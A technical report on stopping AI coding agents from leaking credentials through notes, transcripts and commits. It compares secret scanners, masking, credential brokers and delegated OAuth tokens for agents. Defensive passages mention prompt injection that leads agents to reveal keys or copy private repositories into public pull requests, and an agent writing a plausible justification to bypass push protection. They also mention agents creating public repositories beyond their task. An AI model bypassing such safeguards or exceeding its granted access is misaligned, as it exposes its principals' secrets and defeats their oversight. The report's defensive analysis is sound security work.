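| Scanner | Files flagged | Share of the 1,122 |
|---|---|---|
| gitleaks | 564 | 50.3% |
| TruffleHog | 643 | 57.3% |
| At least one of them | 907 | 80.8% |
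| Neither | 215 | 19.2% |

The scanners gitleaks and TruffleHog agreed on only 300 files. Running gitleaks alone would have missed 558 files, 343 of which TruffleHog would have found, so a second scanner with different rules is worth running.

Apiiro, quoted by Cybernews, attributes the misses to both scanners looking mainly for a provider's prefix or a long random string. A password typed after `PGPASSWORD=` or `mysql -p` is an ordinary word in an ordinary command. A keyword rule could cover `PGPASSWORD=` because it contains the word "password". With `mysql -p`, the only clue is a single letter, which other programs use differently. In `mkdir -p backups`, for example, it means "create any missing folders". A rule that flagged every `-p` would be useless, so each program that accepts a password this way needs its own rule.

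The 80.8% figure may overstate the share of secrets the scanners find. It is a percentage of files, so a file with two passwords counts as found even if the scanners flagged only one. Apiiro's search also determined which files were in the comparison, so a password that Apiiro overlooked can't appear among the misses. On the other hand, some of the untested credentials may have been dummy values, which scanners are right to ignore.

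### Replacing known values

Exact-value masking can find the passwords that both scanners missed. It works as follows:

1. At the start of a session, the host loads the credentials that the agent's programs can use, each with a name.
2. A program runs and prints its output.
3. The host searches the output for every value on the list and replaces each one with its name.
4. The host adds the cleaned output to the context and the transcript.

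If the password from the migration example is on the list, `PGPASSWORD=dummy-pass-123` becomes `PGPASSWORD=[DB_PASSWORD]`. This works even though the password looks like ordinary text, and the colleague who reads the log can still see which credential the command used. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, keeps a registry of secrets for this purpose.

False alarms are rare unless the password is also a common word. If the password is `prod`, the host will also mask the word where it refers to the production server, and a reader may be able to work out the password from the surrounding text. Masking can also damage a file. An agent that reads a masked copy of `.env`, changes the port number and saves the whole file may overwrite the real password with `[DB_PASSWORD]`. Hosts should therefore have the agent edit single lines of such files or use a separate tool to change settings.

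The search fails whenever the credential appears in a form that isn't on the list:

| What appears in the output | Why the search misses it |
|---|---|
| `Basic YWRtaW46ZHVtbXktcGFzcy0xMjM=` | A request header contains the username and password in base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse |
| `p%40ss`, for the password `p@ss` | Web addresses and connection strings replace some characters with codes |
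| `dummy-pass-1` at the end of a log | The host shortened the output before searching it |
| A private key with a line number before each line | The list contains the key as one unbroken value |
| A token that a server issued during the task | Nobody has added it to the list |
| A screenshot of the terminal | The file contains pixels, not text |

Developers can close some of these gaps by having the host search the output before shortening it, look for each line of a private key separately, and add common encodings to the list. Base64 converts three characters at a time, so the encoded form of a password can depend on the length of the username in front of it. Decoding anything that looks like base64 and searching the result is therefore more reliable than storing one encoded copy.

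Scanning for new credentials depends on the tool that creates them. If the agent generates a password for a new database user during the migration, the tool has to register that password before it prints anything. The host could run text recognition on screenshots before searching them, but an exact search would miss a credential if even one character were misread.

The list is sensitive because it gathers all of the agent's credentials in one place. It belongs in the host or another component that already has access to those credentials. An organisation that uploaded the list to an outside scanning service would disclose the credentials to that service.

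### Why most alerts can be false

Scanning for unknown credentials can also produce many false alarms, because most text doesn't contain any credentials. Suppose someone ran gitleaks and TruffleHog on all 104,185 public copies of the settings file. Judging by Apiiro's comparison, the scanners would flag 907 of the 1,122 files that contain a secret. They would also flag some of the 103,063 clean files, but the comparison doesn't show how many. If we assume they wrongly flagged 1% of them, they would produce about 1,031 false alarms, and only 907 of the 1,938 alerts, or 47%, would be real.

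This share is called precision. Recall is the share of real secrets that a scanner finds, and it stays at 80.8% in this example while precision varies widely with the assumed rate of false alarms:

| Clean files wrongly flagged (assumed) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 103 | 90% |
| 1% | 1,031 | 47% |
| 5% | 5,153 | 15% |

At the 1% rate, 102,247 files would produce no alert, and 215 of them would contain a secret. A clean result would therefore lower the chance that a file contains one from about one in 93 to one in 476. That is a useful reduction, but the remaining secrets are mostly passwords of a kind the scanners can't recognise, so scanning again with the same rules won't find them.

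Precision can be much lower in practice. Wang and colleagues ran TruffleHog on a large collection of public repositories, then had security experts review 2,000 of its alerts. Fewer than 3.4% were genuine leaks. The rest were mostly default values, placeholders and repetitive strings. Two rules, for GitHub and GitLab tokens, produced 72.4% of all alerts, and many of these were for commit identifiers. Li and colleagues found a similarly low rate of real leaks in agent skills, where only 22 of 433 suspicious print statements exposed a secret.

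In well-maintained projects, almost every alert can be false because there are so few secrets to find. Mishra ran two scanners on three established open-source Python projects. Gitleaks produced 12 alerts and TruffleHog produced 27, all of them false. Mishra's own scanner produced ten false alarms on the same projects. Six came from a documentation template that had the words "username" and "password" where the real values would go.

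*Secrets That Survive Everything* argues that people turn off a scanner that produces hundreds of false alarms, and that each one makes people more likely to dismiss a real credential. A false alarm could also block an agent's commit or remove a harmless value from its note.

### What language models add

Researchers report much better precision from detectors that use a model to filter the candidates. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) combined an older language model, GPT-2, with a small classifier and got some of the highest scores. The table lists these scores with the results from Rahman's two studies and *Argus*.

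| Detector | Test material | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier based on GPT-2 | Labelled strings from code repositories | 99.7% | 95.9% |
| *Argus* | 97 cases from a TruffleHog scan, 57 of them genuine | 96.4% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4o, shown several examples | 3,000 strings from code, half of them genuine | 93.3% | 94.7% |
| *IssueGuard* | Labelled strings from bug reports | 92.5% | 92.9% |
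| *IssueGuard* | 178 real repositories | 51.0% | 86.7% |

The last two rows come from the same model. It did far worse on real repositories, where about half of its alerts were false, than on the benchmark its developers had built. The other figures in the table could also fall on real repositories.

A scanner's measured precision depends partly on the mixture of real and harmless strings in the test. Rahman, Wahab and colleagues tested GPT-4o on equal numbers of each, but only 15% of the candidates in the collection they drew from were real. If GPT-4o made errors at the same rates on the whole collection, its precision would fall from 93% to about 72%.

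A less obvious weakness of the recall figures is that they leave out any password that no pattern picked out. In both of Rahman's studies, the strings came from a search with the same 761 patterns, and the cases for *Argus* came from TruffleHog, so the model was never tested on passwords that those searches missed. This probably explains much of why TruffleHog had a recall of 94% on the *IssueGuard* benchmark but flagged only 57% of Apiiro's files. The collection of code also contained few ordinary passwords. Of its 15,084 genuine secrets, 5,791 were private keys and only 150 (1%) were labelled as passwords, whereas database passwords made up more than a quarter of the secrets in Apiiro's settings files.

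All of these models are old, and a current one may judge candidates better. But a filter that runs after a pattern search can't recover a password the search missed. To catch passwords in `mysql -p` commands, the model would have to search the whole text itself, which takes more computation and creates many more chances for false alarms. There seems to be no published test of this on agents' notes or settings files.

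Where the model runs matters too, because an outside provider would receive the real credentials among the candidates. Rahman, Wahab and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a company's own server. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 98.5%.

Even an imperfect detector can be better than relying on people. In the user study for *IssueGuard*, 50 developers, testers and managers submitted ten bug reports each, half of them with the tool. They knew to look for secrets, yet 66% submitted at least one when checking by hand. The tool flagged the secrets they had overlooked. Some participants had prior ties to the researchers, but that is unlikely to have made them miss more secrets. A developer who plans to read an agent's note before it goes out should also run a scanner on it.

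### Blocking a push

GitHub and GitLab can scan a push and reject it if it contains a credential they recognise. The error message shows what kind of secret was found and where, so the developer or agent can remove it from the commit history and push again.

GitHub calls this push protection and has offered it free for public repositories since May 2023. It blocks only types of secret with a low rate of false alarms, so that a block is worth investigating (GitHub, 2023). By early 2024, GitHub's secret scanning covered more than 200 types of token from over 180 providers, according to *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (GitHub, 2024). GitLab also has push protection, which checks files of any name for known token formats, according to the Japanese edition of its guide to the settings-file leak.

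Both services therefore miss many passwords by design. GitGuardian, which sells a competing product, points out that secrets without a standard format vary too much for fixed rules to catch them all without excessive false alarms. A service that blocked every push containing strings like `dummy-pass-123` would interrupt so much ordinary work that developers would learn to override it.

GitHub lets developers override a push protection block if they give a reason, such as that the value is for testing or that they must fix an outage first. A company can instead require someone else to review each request, and GitHub (2024) added counts of these requests and their average review time. Organisations can also see how many secrets push protection has blocked and how many their developers pushed anyway, according to GitHub's *Enhanced push protection features for developers and organizations*.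 But there seems to be no public figure for how often developers override a block, and no independent test of the share of secrets that push protection catches. GitHub could publish the override rate from data it already collects.

Apiiro's results show that recognisable credentials do get through. The public settings files included 23 AWS keys and 42 tokens for GitHub, GitLab and npm, all from services whose credentials often have a known format. Some developers may have overridden a block or turned the protection off, and some keys may have been in a format or position that the rules didn't cover.

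The override is more of a concern when agents push code. The sample message in Microsoft's *Examine GitHub Push Protection* recommends removing the secret but also lets the user request a bypass with a justification. An agent trying to finish its task could easily write a plausible one. Companies that let agents push should require a person to approve these requests. The sample message also prints the first characters of the detected key, but an agent would need only the file, the line and the type of secret.

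### Finding credentials that have already leaked

A scan after publication can alert the owner that a credential needs to be rotated, though it comes too late to prevent the exposure. It can also use broader rules than a check that blocks work, because a false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time but doesn't stop anyone from pushing.

These scans have to include old versions of files. According to GitLab, hundreds of the secrets in Apiiro's wider search existed only in repository history, in files since deleted. GitLab customers on the top plan can scan every project each week, and the first scheduled scan covers the history. The scan looks for the same token formats as push protection. It can find a token pushed before the protection was on, but it will also miss a database password that push protection doesn't recognise.

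Scanning repositories also misses credentials that reach the public another way. Lakera found credentials in npm packages by following the registry's feed of changes, downloading each new or updated package and extracting any Claude Code settings file. *SecretSifter* (2026) describes a scanner for running websites, which can find keys in the pages and scripts that a site sends to its visitors. In a demonstration on a mock insurance site with fake credentials, the scanner reported 29 serious findings. An agent that builds and publishes a website could expose a key this way even if its repository is clean.

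Looking for a particular file first, as Lakera did, is a good method for teams that use agents. Secrets are common enough in settings files to justify checking each one in a company's own projects. Transcripts, memory files and handoff notes are worth the same search, though they are longer. The developer can also read the list of approved commands in a settings file herself, which usually takes a few minutes. A password after `mysql -p` is obvious to someone who knows the command.

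## Withholding the secret value from the agent

Withholding a password from an agent is more reliable than scanning for one it has already received, because the agent can't copy a value it never held, whether as plain text, in an encoded form or in a screenshot. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) makes the same argument about attackers, who can't trick an agent into revealing a secret it has never seen. But according to VentureBeat, agents in most production deployments still hold their login tokens.

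The agent's programs need a credential to log in, so something must supply it when they do. The table lists three designs for this, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Design | What the agent handles | Where the real value is during use |
|---|---|---|
| Secret reference | A name, such as `DB_PASSWORD` | In the program that runs the agent's command |
| Tool server | A tool, such as `run_migration` | In the tool server |
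| Credential broker | A placeholder that looks like a key | In the broker, outside the agent's environment |

A broker hides the value no better than a well-made tool server does, but it also works with ordinary programs that nobody has adapted for agents.

### Secret references

A secret reference is a name or placeholder that stands for a credential and is useless without access to the store where the credential is kept. Docker's *Manage credentials* gives the example `op://Work/Anthropic/credential`, which points to an entry in the password manager 1Password. An agent can safely put this line in a handoff note. A colleague with access to the entry can use the line to retrieve the credential, and anyone else learns only that the entry exists.

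Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK*, describe how the coding agent OpenHands resolves references. Each session has its own registry of names and values. In the migration example, it would work like this:

1. The agent writes `PGPASSWORD="$DB_PASSWORD" psql -f add_column.sql`.
2. The shell tool searches the command for names in the registry and finds `DB_PASSWORD`.
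3. The tool exports the value as an environment variable and runs the command.
4. The database accepts the login.
5. The tool replaces any copy of the password in the output with a fixed mask.

If a program runs before any command has named the password, it has no copy of the password to print in a crash report. The registry can also hold a function that fetches a fresh token, and a user can replace a value during the session.

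The weakness is that the real password enters a process that the agent controls. The mask covers only the output, so if the program writes the password to a configuration file, the agent may later commit that file. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* similarly warns that a secret from a secure store is still exposed to the agent's code once someone injects it into the environment.

### Tool servers that keep the credential

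A tool server runs outside the agent's environment, performs an action with its own credential and returns only the result. In an example from Anthropic, the server accepts Git commands from the agent and passes them to a proxy on the host, which adds the login before contacting the repository. Docker has a gateway that logs in to MCP servers for the agent and keeps their credentials on the host.

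Podala Narasimha's design is for agents that look after Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The agent has no network route to the cluster's controls, so it can change something only through tool servers, which get their credentials from a secret manager and never return them. In one example, an alert reports errors in a shop's checkout:

1. The agent reads the logs through a tool that removes keys and tokens from them.
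2. It proposes restarting the checkout service.
3. A gateway holds the request until an engineer approves that exact action.
4. The tool server restarts the service.

The agent can describe all of this in its report without having handled a credential. The logs are the weakest part, because the tool still has to recognise any keys in them.

For the database migration, the agent could call `run_migration` with the file name and get back a short summary of the result. As with any other tool, the server would have to write its own error messages instead of passing on the database's.

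Someone has to write a tool for each kind of action, and an agent that needs something else gets stuck or looks for another way. A more general tool, such as one that runs any database query, avoids this but also lets the agent read a table that contains other people's tokens.

### One request through a credential broker

A credential broker adds the real credential to a request on its way out. Suppose the agent has finished the migration and wants to post its note to a ticket. The company has registered the ticket service's token with the broker, and inside the agent's environment the variable `TICKET_TOKEN` contains only `placeholder-7f3a`. The agent writes this command:

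```
curl -X POST https://tickets.example.com/tickets/482/comments \
  -H "Authorization: Bearer $TICKET_TOKEN" \
  -d '{"text": "Migration finished, 3 changes applied"}'
```

A broker with a full set of checks would handle it as follows:

1. The shell fills in the variable, so the request leaves the agent's environment with the header `Authorization: Bearer placeholder-7f3a`.
2. The broker identifies the session that sent the request and checks that this session may use the ticket token.
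3. It compares the destination, `tickets.example.com`, with the hosts allowed for the token.
4. It checks the method and path. This session may add a comment with `POST`, but a request to delete the ticket would fail here.
5. It replaces the placeholder, and the service receives `Authorization: Bearer dummy-token-456`.
6. The service replies `201 Created` and returns the text of the comment. The broker removes any copy of the token from the reply and passes on the rest.
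7. The host adds the reply to the agent's context.

The context and transcript now contain the command and the reply. If the agent had used verbose mode, they would also contain the placeholder, and a later handoff might too. A contractor who copied the placeholder from the ticket couldn't use it, because the ticket service doesn't recognise it and the broker accepts it only from a permitted session.

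Not every broker makes all these checks. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) comes closest. The agent first requests permission for one kind of action and receives a handle that works only in its own session. The broker then checks the host, method, path, size and structure of each request, and rejects repeats of earlier ones. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a design for healthcare companies, puts a proxy beside each agent to limit the destination, size and frequency of its requests.

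Anthropic's vaults, which hold credentials for agents that run on its servers, check less. According to Anthropic's *Credentials*, a developer can list up to 16 hosts for a credential but can't restrict it to certain paths, so the ticket token would work for anything the ticket service lets the token's owner do. The developer can also allow the credential on every host that the agent can reach. Pluto Security, which tested Anthropic's service, found that agents can reach the whole internet by default. If the developer kept that default and allowed the credential on every host, the broker would put the real token into any request that contained the placeholder, whatever website it was sent to.

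### When the broker fills in the note

Some brokers can publish a credential by inserting it into the work an agent sends. Docker's broker normally changes only the login header, but for what Docker calls custom secrets, it replaces the placeholder with the real value anywhere in a request to an allowed host. Some services need this because they expect the key in the request body.

Suppose the agent's first attempt to post the note fails, and the agent adds the failed request, which contains `placeholder-7f3a`, to the note as evidence. When it posts the note to the same ticket service, the broker replaces the placeholder with the real token, and everyone who can read the ticket can see it. The agent never saw the token, and a scan of the note before posting would have found only the placeholder. There seems to be no report of this happening, but it follows from how the substitution works.

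Anthropic lets developers turn off substitution in the body. The placeholder in the note then reaches the ticket unchanged and does no harm. Developers should allow substitution in the body only for services that need it, and preferably never for one where the agent also posts text.

### Git, remote logins and databases

Vyskočil and colleagues' container environment, Terok, uses a broker for the code repository login and for the agent's own key to its model provider. The researchers call the second case puzzling because the program that has to use the key must not see it. Terok keeps both credentials outside the container and adds them to outgoing requests.

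Terok also gives each task a private copy of the repository. The agent can commit and push there freely, and the user decides what to forward to the real repository. If a password got into a commit some other way, the user could notice it before colleagues were able to read it. Terok doesn't yet pass pull requests through this copy, though its developers plan to add that feature.

For remote logins over SSH, Docker lets programs in the agent's environment request signatures from a key that stays on the host. The agent can't copy the key into a handoff, but it can use the key on any server that accepts it and that the network rules allow. CapSeal avoids this by having the broker run the remote command itself, after checking the command and the server's identity.

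Docker's broker, like Anthropic's, works on web requests. The migration example logs in through the database's own protocol, so the database would receive the placeholder as the password and reject it. A tool server is therefore the better choice for the migration, even in a company that uses a broker for everything else.

### What has been tested

| System | Design | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
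| OpenHands | Secret reference | Tests of reliability and coding ability, but none of leaks |
| Podala Narasimha's Kubernetes design | Tool servers | Worked examples, no measurements |
| Terok | Broker | A description of the working software, no tests |
| Anthropic's vaults | Broker | Documentation, and Pluto Security's outside test of the service |
| Docker's sandboxes | Broker | Documentation |
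| CapSeal | Broker | A test of a prototype |
| Corvic Security Vault | Broker | 16 checks by the company that sells it |

Jin and colleagues prompted agents to reveal an API key for a web service. The key leaked in every trial when the agent held it directly and in none when CapSeal held it. The design nearly guarantees this result, since the agent had no key to reveal. In the same test with an SSH key, no system leaked anything, so that result doesn't favour CapSeal.

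The CapSeal evaluation also included prompts asking agents to use a credential on a forbidden host or for a forbidden command. No attempt succeeded, with or without CapSeal, so the test doesn't show whether the broker's detailed checks prevent misuse.

On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues ran 16 checks on their company's vault, which passed them all. A program in the agent's environment made an authenticated request to GitHub without holding the token. The researchers looked for credentials in the program's 20 environment variables and in 12 places where credential files are usually stored, and found none. They also sent requests to three websites that return whatever they receive, and none of the replies contained the token.

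These checks cover the obvious places, but the search could have missed a token in an unfamiliar format. The researchers also didn't test redirects, in which a service sends the program to another address. A faulty broker might send the token there too.

None of these tests gave an agent ordinary work and then searched its notes and commits for credentials. The case for brokers in handoffs therefore rests mainly on the principle that an agent can't copy a credential it doesn't have. This is a strong argument for any credential the broker covers.

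### Credentials that still reach the agent

A broker protects only the credentials it has on record. Suppose the migration includes a new reporting tool that needs its own API key. The agent asks a service to create the key, and the service returns it in the reply. The broker has no record of the key, so it passes it on to the agent. A tool server could instead save the key directly in the store and return only a reference. Logins have the same problem. Docker warns that if an agent from another company logs in to a service from inside the sandbox, the real token may end up in the sandbox.

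A service can also return the token it has just received, for example in a detailed error message. CapSeal removes credentials from replies, and so does the open-source project described in dvergr's *Boundary secret injection*. Like any other exact-value masking, a broker that searches for the exact value can miss altered copies, such as encoded ones. Kenney and colleagues' three websites don't provide evidence about returned tokens either, because the broker never sent them the token.

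Signed links are harder to withhold. If the agent asks a storage service for a copy of the migration log, the service may return a signed link, which works for anyone who has it. The link is also the result the agent asked for, and the agent will probably put it in the note so that the colleague can open the log. Removing every signed link would break useful handoffs. A better tool would return a link that requires the reader to log in.

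Moving a key into a vault doesn't delete old copies of it stored elsewhere. *Caging the Agents* reports an audit that found credentials in shell start-up files, `.env` files and configuration files that every user of the machine could read. Anthropic points out that even read-only access to a code folder can expose credentials, and suggests giving the agent only the source files it needs.

Some traffic may also bypass the broker. In NVIDIA's agent environment, OpenShell, a router outside the sandbox adds the key to model requests, but keys for other services can enter the sandbox as environment variables. In OpenAI's set-up, the agent's code can read one key, which the environment needs to connect to OpenAI. That key works only for that connection, which is a sensible precaution when a credential can't be withheld.

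### Misuse and concentrated risk

An agent without the key can still use the access the key provides. In one of Podala Narasimha's examples, which involves no attacker and no leaked secret, an agent makes an outage worse by repeatedly restarting a service whose real problem is a failing database.

Kenney and colleagues rated the likelihood and impact of several threats from one to five, before and after adding a vault, and multiplied the two ratings to score each threat. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a credential with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. The ratings are their judgments, not measurements, but the difference makes sense because a vault changes who holds a credential without changing what the credential permits.

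An agent that never sees a credential may still be able to use it to publish its work. For example, an agent that logs in to GitHub through a broker could create a public repository, as the agents in *PixelLeak* did. Docker's instructions for GitHub use the token from the developer's own `gh` login, so the agent gets the same permissions as `gh`. A broker that checks methods and paths could refuse the request to create a repository, but only if someone has written that rule.

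A broker also gathers many credentials in one place, which makes it a valuable target. Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which in June 2024 detected unauthorised access to the store where users kept secrets for their hosted applications. It advised affected users to rotate their secrets. If the secrets had been kept on users' own machines, an intruder would have had to break into each one.

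Concentration also lets a company log every use of its credentials and replace a leaked key once instead of looking for every copy. In Anthropic's vaults, a running agent uses the new key from its next request, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*. For a company that can protect one server well, these benefits usually outweigh the risk. On a developer's own machine, the gain depends on how the broker stores the credentials. Terok encrypts them with the computer's security chip if there is one, while Docker falls back to an ordinary file on Linux machines that have no password store.

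### The cost of running a broker

Withholding the secret adds little delay. In Jin and colleagues' test, CapSeal raised the typical time for a web request on a local machine from 0.16 to 0.31 milliseconds. By comparison, a single call to a language model usually takes 1 to 30 seconds, according to Wang and colleagues.

Set-up takes more effort, mainly because of encryption. Programs normally encrypt web requests so that only the service can read them, so a broker in between can't find the placeholder. The usual solution, described in Anthropic's guide, is for the broker to decrypt the request, replace the placeholder and encrypt the request again. For programs to accept this, someone has to install the broker's certificate in the agent's environment. The broker can then read everything in those requests, not only the credentials.

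Some programs also need their own settings. Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem* includes a separate certificate setting for programs that run on Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. Anthropic notes that Node.js's standard function for web requests also ignores proxy settings unless the developer changes another option. Custom tools avoid the certificate problem because the tool server makes its own encrypted connection to the service.

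Debugging is harder when nobody can look at the key. Docker doesn't show a custom secret again once it's saved, so a developer who suspects a typo has to re-enter the whole value. Docker also doesn't apply changes in a secret shared by all sandboxes to those already running, so an agent may keep failing with the old key after the developer has replaced it. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* explains that if a service receives the literal placeholder, either its host is missing from the credential's list or the developer has turned off substitution in that part of the request. For some credentials, Anthropic also offers a check that reports whether the service accepts them.

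Developers under pressure may bypass the broker. Docker advises them not to set API keys by hand inside the sandbox, but that is the quickest fix when a program ignores the proxy. Unattended jobs are likely to prompt this. If an add-on from another company needs a credential that nobody has approved, Docker starts the sandbox without the credential, and a developer who finds a failed job the next morning may paste the key into the sandbox. Nobody seems to have measured how often people do this. A company can make it less tempting by setting up the common services in advance and having the job's error message name the missing approval and the command that grants it.

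## Separate, limited identities for agents

A broker hides a key from the agent but doesn't change what the key permits, and the key is often the developer's own. If that key leaks some other way, whoever finds it can do everything the developer can, under her name. A company can instead give the agent its own identity and issue it a credential for each task. If that credential is copied into a handoff, it is still exposed, but it is much less useful to whoever finds it.

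### What changes when an agent stops borrowing keys

| | The developer's own key | A credential issued to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Name in the service's records | The developer | The agent, acting for the developer |
| What it permits | Everything the key allows her to do | The actions this task needs |
| How long it works | Often until someone revokes it | Minutes or hours |
| Who can use a copy | Anyone | Only a program with the agent's private key, if the service checks for one |
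| Work after a leak | Replace the key in every program that uses it | Cut off one agent |

A company doesn't have to adopt all of this at once. Shorter lifetimes, for example, help even if every token remains a bearer credential.

A token can also be restricted by destination. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) describes an OAuth extension that limits a token to one audience, the service that should accept it. For example, a token for the ticket system won't work at the code repository.

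*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) names two standard ways to make a token sender-constrained, meaning tied to its holder. With mutual TLS, the agent's software proves that it has a private key when it opens the encrypted connection. With DPoP ("demonstrating proof of possession"), the software signs a short proof for each request. Either way, the service refuses a token that arrives without the proof. If the agent pastes a sender-constrained token into its migration note, the contractors can read it but can't use it.

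This protection depends on where the private key is stored. If the host keeps it in a file in the project folder, one careless commit can publish the key along with the token. The key belongs in secure hardware or in a component outside the agent's environment.

### A delegation through token exchange

The usual standard for delegating work to an agent is OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, *RFC 8693*, 2020). It defines how a program can request a new security token from an authorization server, the system that issues a company's tokens. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, the agent presents both its own credential and the user's original token.

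Suppose the agent has finished the migration and needs to comment on ticket 482 for the developer. The request could contain these fields, with one on each line for readability:

```
grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
subject_token=DEVELOPER_TOKEN
subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
actor_token=AGENT_TOKEN
actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
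audience=tickets
scope=ticket-482:comment
```

The exchange then works as follows:

1. The developer has already logged in, so the host has a token that represents her. It also has a token that represents the agent.
2. The host sends both tokens to the authorization server, with the name of the ticket service and the one permission it wants.
3. The server checks that both tokens are genuine, that this agent may act for this developer, and that she is allowed to comment on the ticket herself.
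4. The server issues a new token for the ticket service.
5. The host uses the new token to post the comment. The ticket service checks the audience, scope and expiry, and records both the agent and the developer.
6. Fifteen minutes after the server issued the token, it stops working.

Decoded, the new token might contain:

```json
{
  "sub": "developer-17",
  "act": { "sub": "migration-agent" },
  "aud": "tickets",
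  "scope": "ticket-482:comment",
  "iat": 1796130000,
  "exp": 1796130900,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "fingerprint-of-the-agents-key" }
}
```

The `sub` field identifies the person the agent is working for, and `act` identifies the agent. The two times are 900 seconds apart. The last field ties the token to the agent's private key through DPoP.

Both tokens in the request are probably more powerful than the token it returns. If the agent ran a command to make the exchange, the developer's token would be in the transcript. The host or a broker should therefore make the exchange and keep the two original tokens out of the agent's context.

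Token exchange has a second mode, impersonation, which leaves no record of the agent. The new token has no `act` field, and the tutorial site Token Protocol Explorer describes it as indistinguishable from one the user acquired herself. A company that wants to know which actions came from an agent has to choose the delegation mode of token exchange.

### Passing on the authority to continue

Suppose the migration could slow the database down, so the migration agent asks a monitoring agent to watch the database overnight. The migration agent could quickly give it access by pasting its own login token into the message. But then anyone who reads the message has the token, and the database can't tell the two agents apart.

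*Agent Authenticator*, the proposal for tying agents' credentials to hardware, avoids this with mandates. A mandate is a signed statement of what one agent may do, and it identifies that agent by the fingerprint of its key. An agent can delegate part of its work only if its own mandate allows this, and the new mandate can't include any service, action or time that the old one didn't. A handoff built on this idea could work like this:

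1. The migration agent requests a mandate for the monitoring agent to read performance figures from `db1` and comment on ticket 482 until 07:00.
2. The system that manages mandates checks that the migration agent has these permissions itself and may pass them on. It then records the mandate with the fingerprint of the monitoring agent's key.
3. The migration agent sends the message below.
4. The monitoring agent proves that it holds its own private key and names the mandate.
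5. It receives its own short-lived token and can renew it until 07:00.

```
Task: watch db1 for slow queries until 07:00, report on ticket 482
Recipient: monitoring-agent
Mandate: migration-482-monitoring
```

This message contains no secrets. A contractor who copies the mandate's name can't use the mandate without the monitoring agent's private key, so the migration agent could even put the message in the ticket.

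Another approach lets the first agent narrow a token by itself. *Delegation Without Trust* describes two kinds of token, macaroons and Biscuit, that let any holder add restrictions. Later holders can't remove them. The migration agent could add "only read performance figures" and "only until 07:00" before passing its token on. *AIP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents, uses Biscuit tokens for chains of agents and records each delegation in the token. A narrowed token may still be a bearer credential, in which case the agent should send it through a private channel and keep it out of any note that other people can read.

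### How far the standards reach

A company can set up delegation from one person to one agent with existing standards, but longer chains are harder. If the monitoring agent gets its token through an exchange, the `act` field can record who delegated to whom by nesting the migration agent inside the monitoring agent. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording the chain doesn't narrow its permissions. They should shrink at each step, but token exchange has no rule that makes the server shrink them.

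*Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues that OAuth was never designed to efficiently handle agents that delegate to other agents. *AI Identity* (April 2026) found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain trace a request back to the person who started it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) summarises a formal result that one unverifiable agent in a chain undermines verification for every agent after it. That review found only two papers on identity and delegation to include, so there is little research on the subject.

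Several groups are working on the gap:

| Work in 2026 | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* | A consistent way to represent agents in different kinds of token | One person's draft, from April |
| *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains* | Rules for preserving and checking a chain over several exchanges | Draft by four people at four companies, from June |
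| AIMS, from a working group of the IETF, the internet standards body | Identity and authorisation for agents, treated as a kind of software workload | Work in progress |
| NIST's project on software and agent identity | Adoption of identity and authorisation for agents | Concept paper and a summary of comments |
| FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys | Logins and delegation for agents that buy things | Working groups formed |

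*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) and *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) both point out that systems have no common rules for using the existing `act` field. Both are drafts, which anyone can submit, and both were set to expire in late 2026, so a company shouldn't build on either as though it were settled. *Agent Authenticator* lists the other three efforts. For now, the safest arrangement is to keep chains short and have one authorization server issue every token in them.

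### The Agent Authenticator proposal

Harish Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, an independent researcher, published *Agent Authenticator* in November 2026. He looked at five incidents from 2025 and 2026 and found four classes of failure:

| Failure class | What goes wrong | What the design does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambient bearer secrets | The agent and other programs on the machine can read credentials that work from anywhere | Keeps private keys in secure hardware |
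| Controls inside the agent | Text that misleads the agent can also switch off its safeguards | Has a separate program check each request |
| Over-broad scope | The credential permits more than the task needs, for longer than it needs | Limits the agent to a mandate signed by a person |
| Missing attribution | The service can't tell the agent from its user | Ties every request to the mandate and the person who signed it |

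All five incidents involved attackers. In one, malicious versions of the Nx software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. In another, a planted bug report caused an agent to copy material from private repositories into a public pull request. The agent could do this because one token covered every repository the user could reach. A token like that would make an accident just as damaging, so the classes are useful for accidents too, although Ganesan didn't derive them from accidents.

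The design borrows from passkeys, which are login keys that stay in a phone or computer and work only with the site they were made for. A person normally has to approve each use of a passkey, so an agent can't work with one unattended. Ganesan's authenticator is a separate program that holds the agent's keys, with a different key for every service. To post the ticket comment, it would work as follows:

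1. The developer reads a plain-language summary of the mandate and signs it with her own passkey. The mandate lists the services and actions the agent may use, the actions that need her approval each time, and an expiry date.
2. The agent asks to post the comment.
3. The host takes the service's address from the live connection. The model can't supply a different one.
4. The authenticator checks the request against the mandate. If the action needs approval, it sends a summary of exactly that action to the developer's phone.
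5. The authenticator signs the request with the key for the ticket service and adds an entry to a log that the agent can't alter.
6. The ticket service checks the signature and the mandate, then issues a short-lived token tied to the agent's key.

Nobody has tested this design, and Ganesan hasn't built a full version or reported any measurements. He judges qualitatively that it would have blocked three of the five incidents and contained the other two. He also acknowledges that most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature, and that developers may approve requests on their phones as carelessly as they do at the keyboard.

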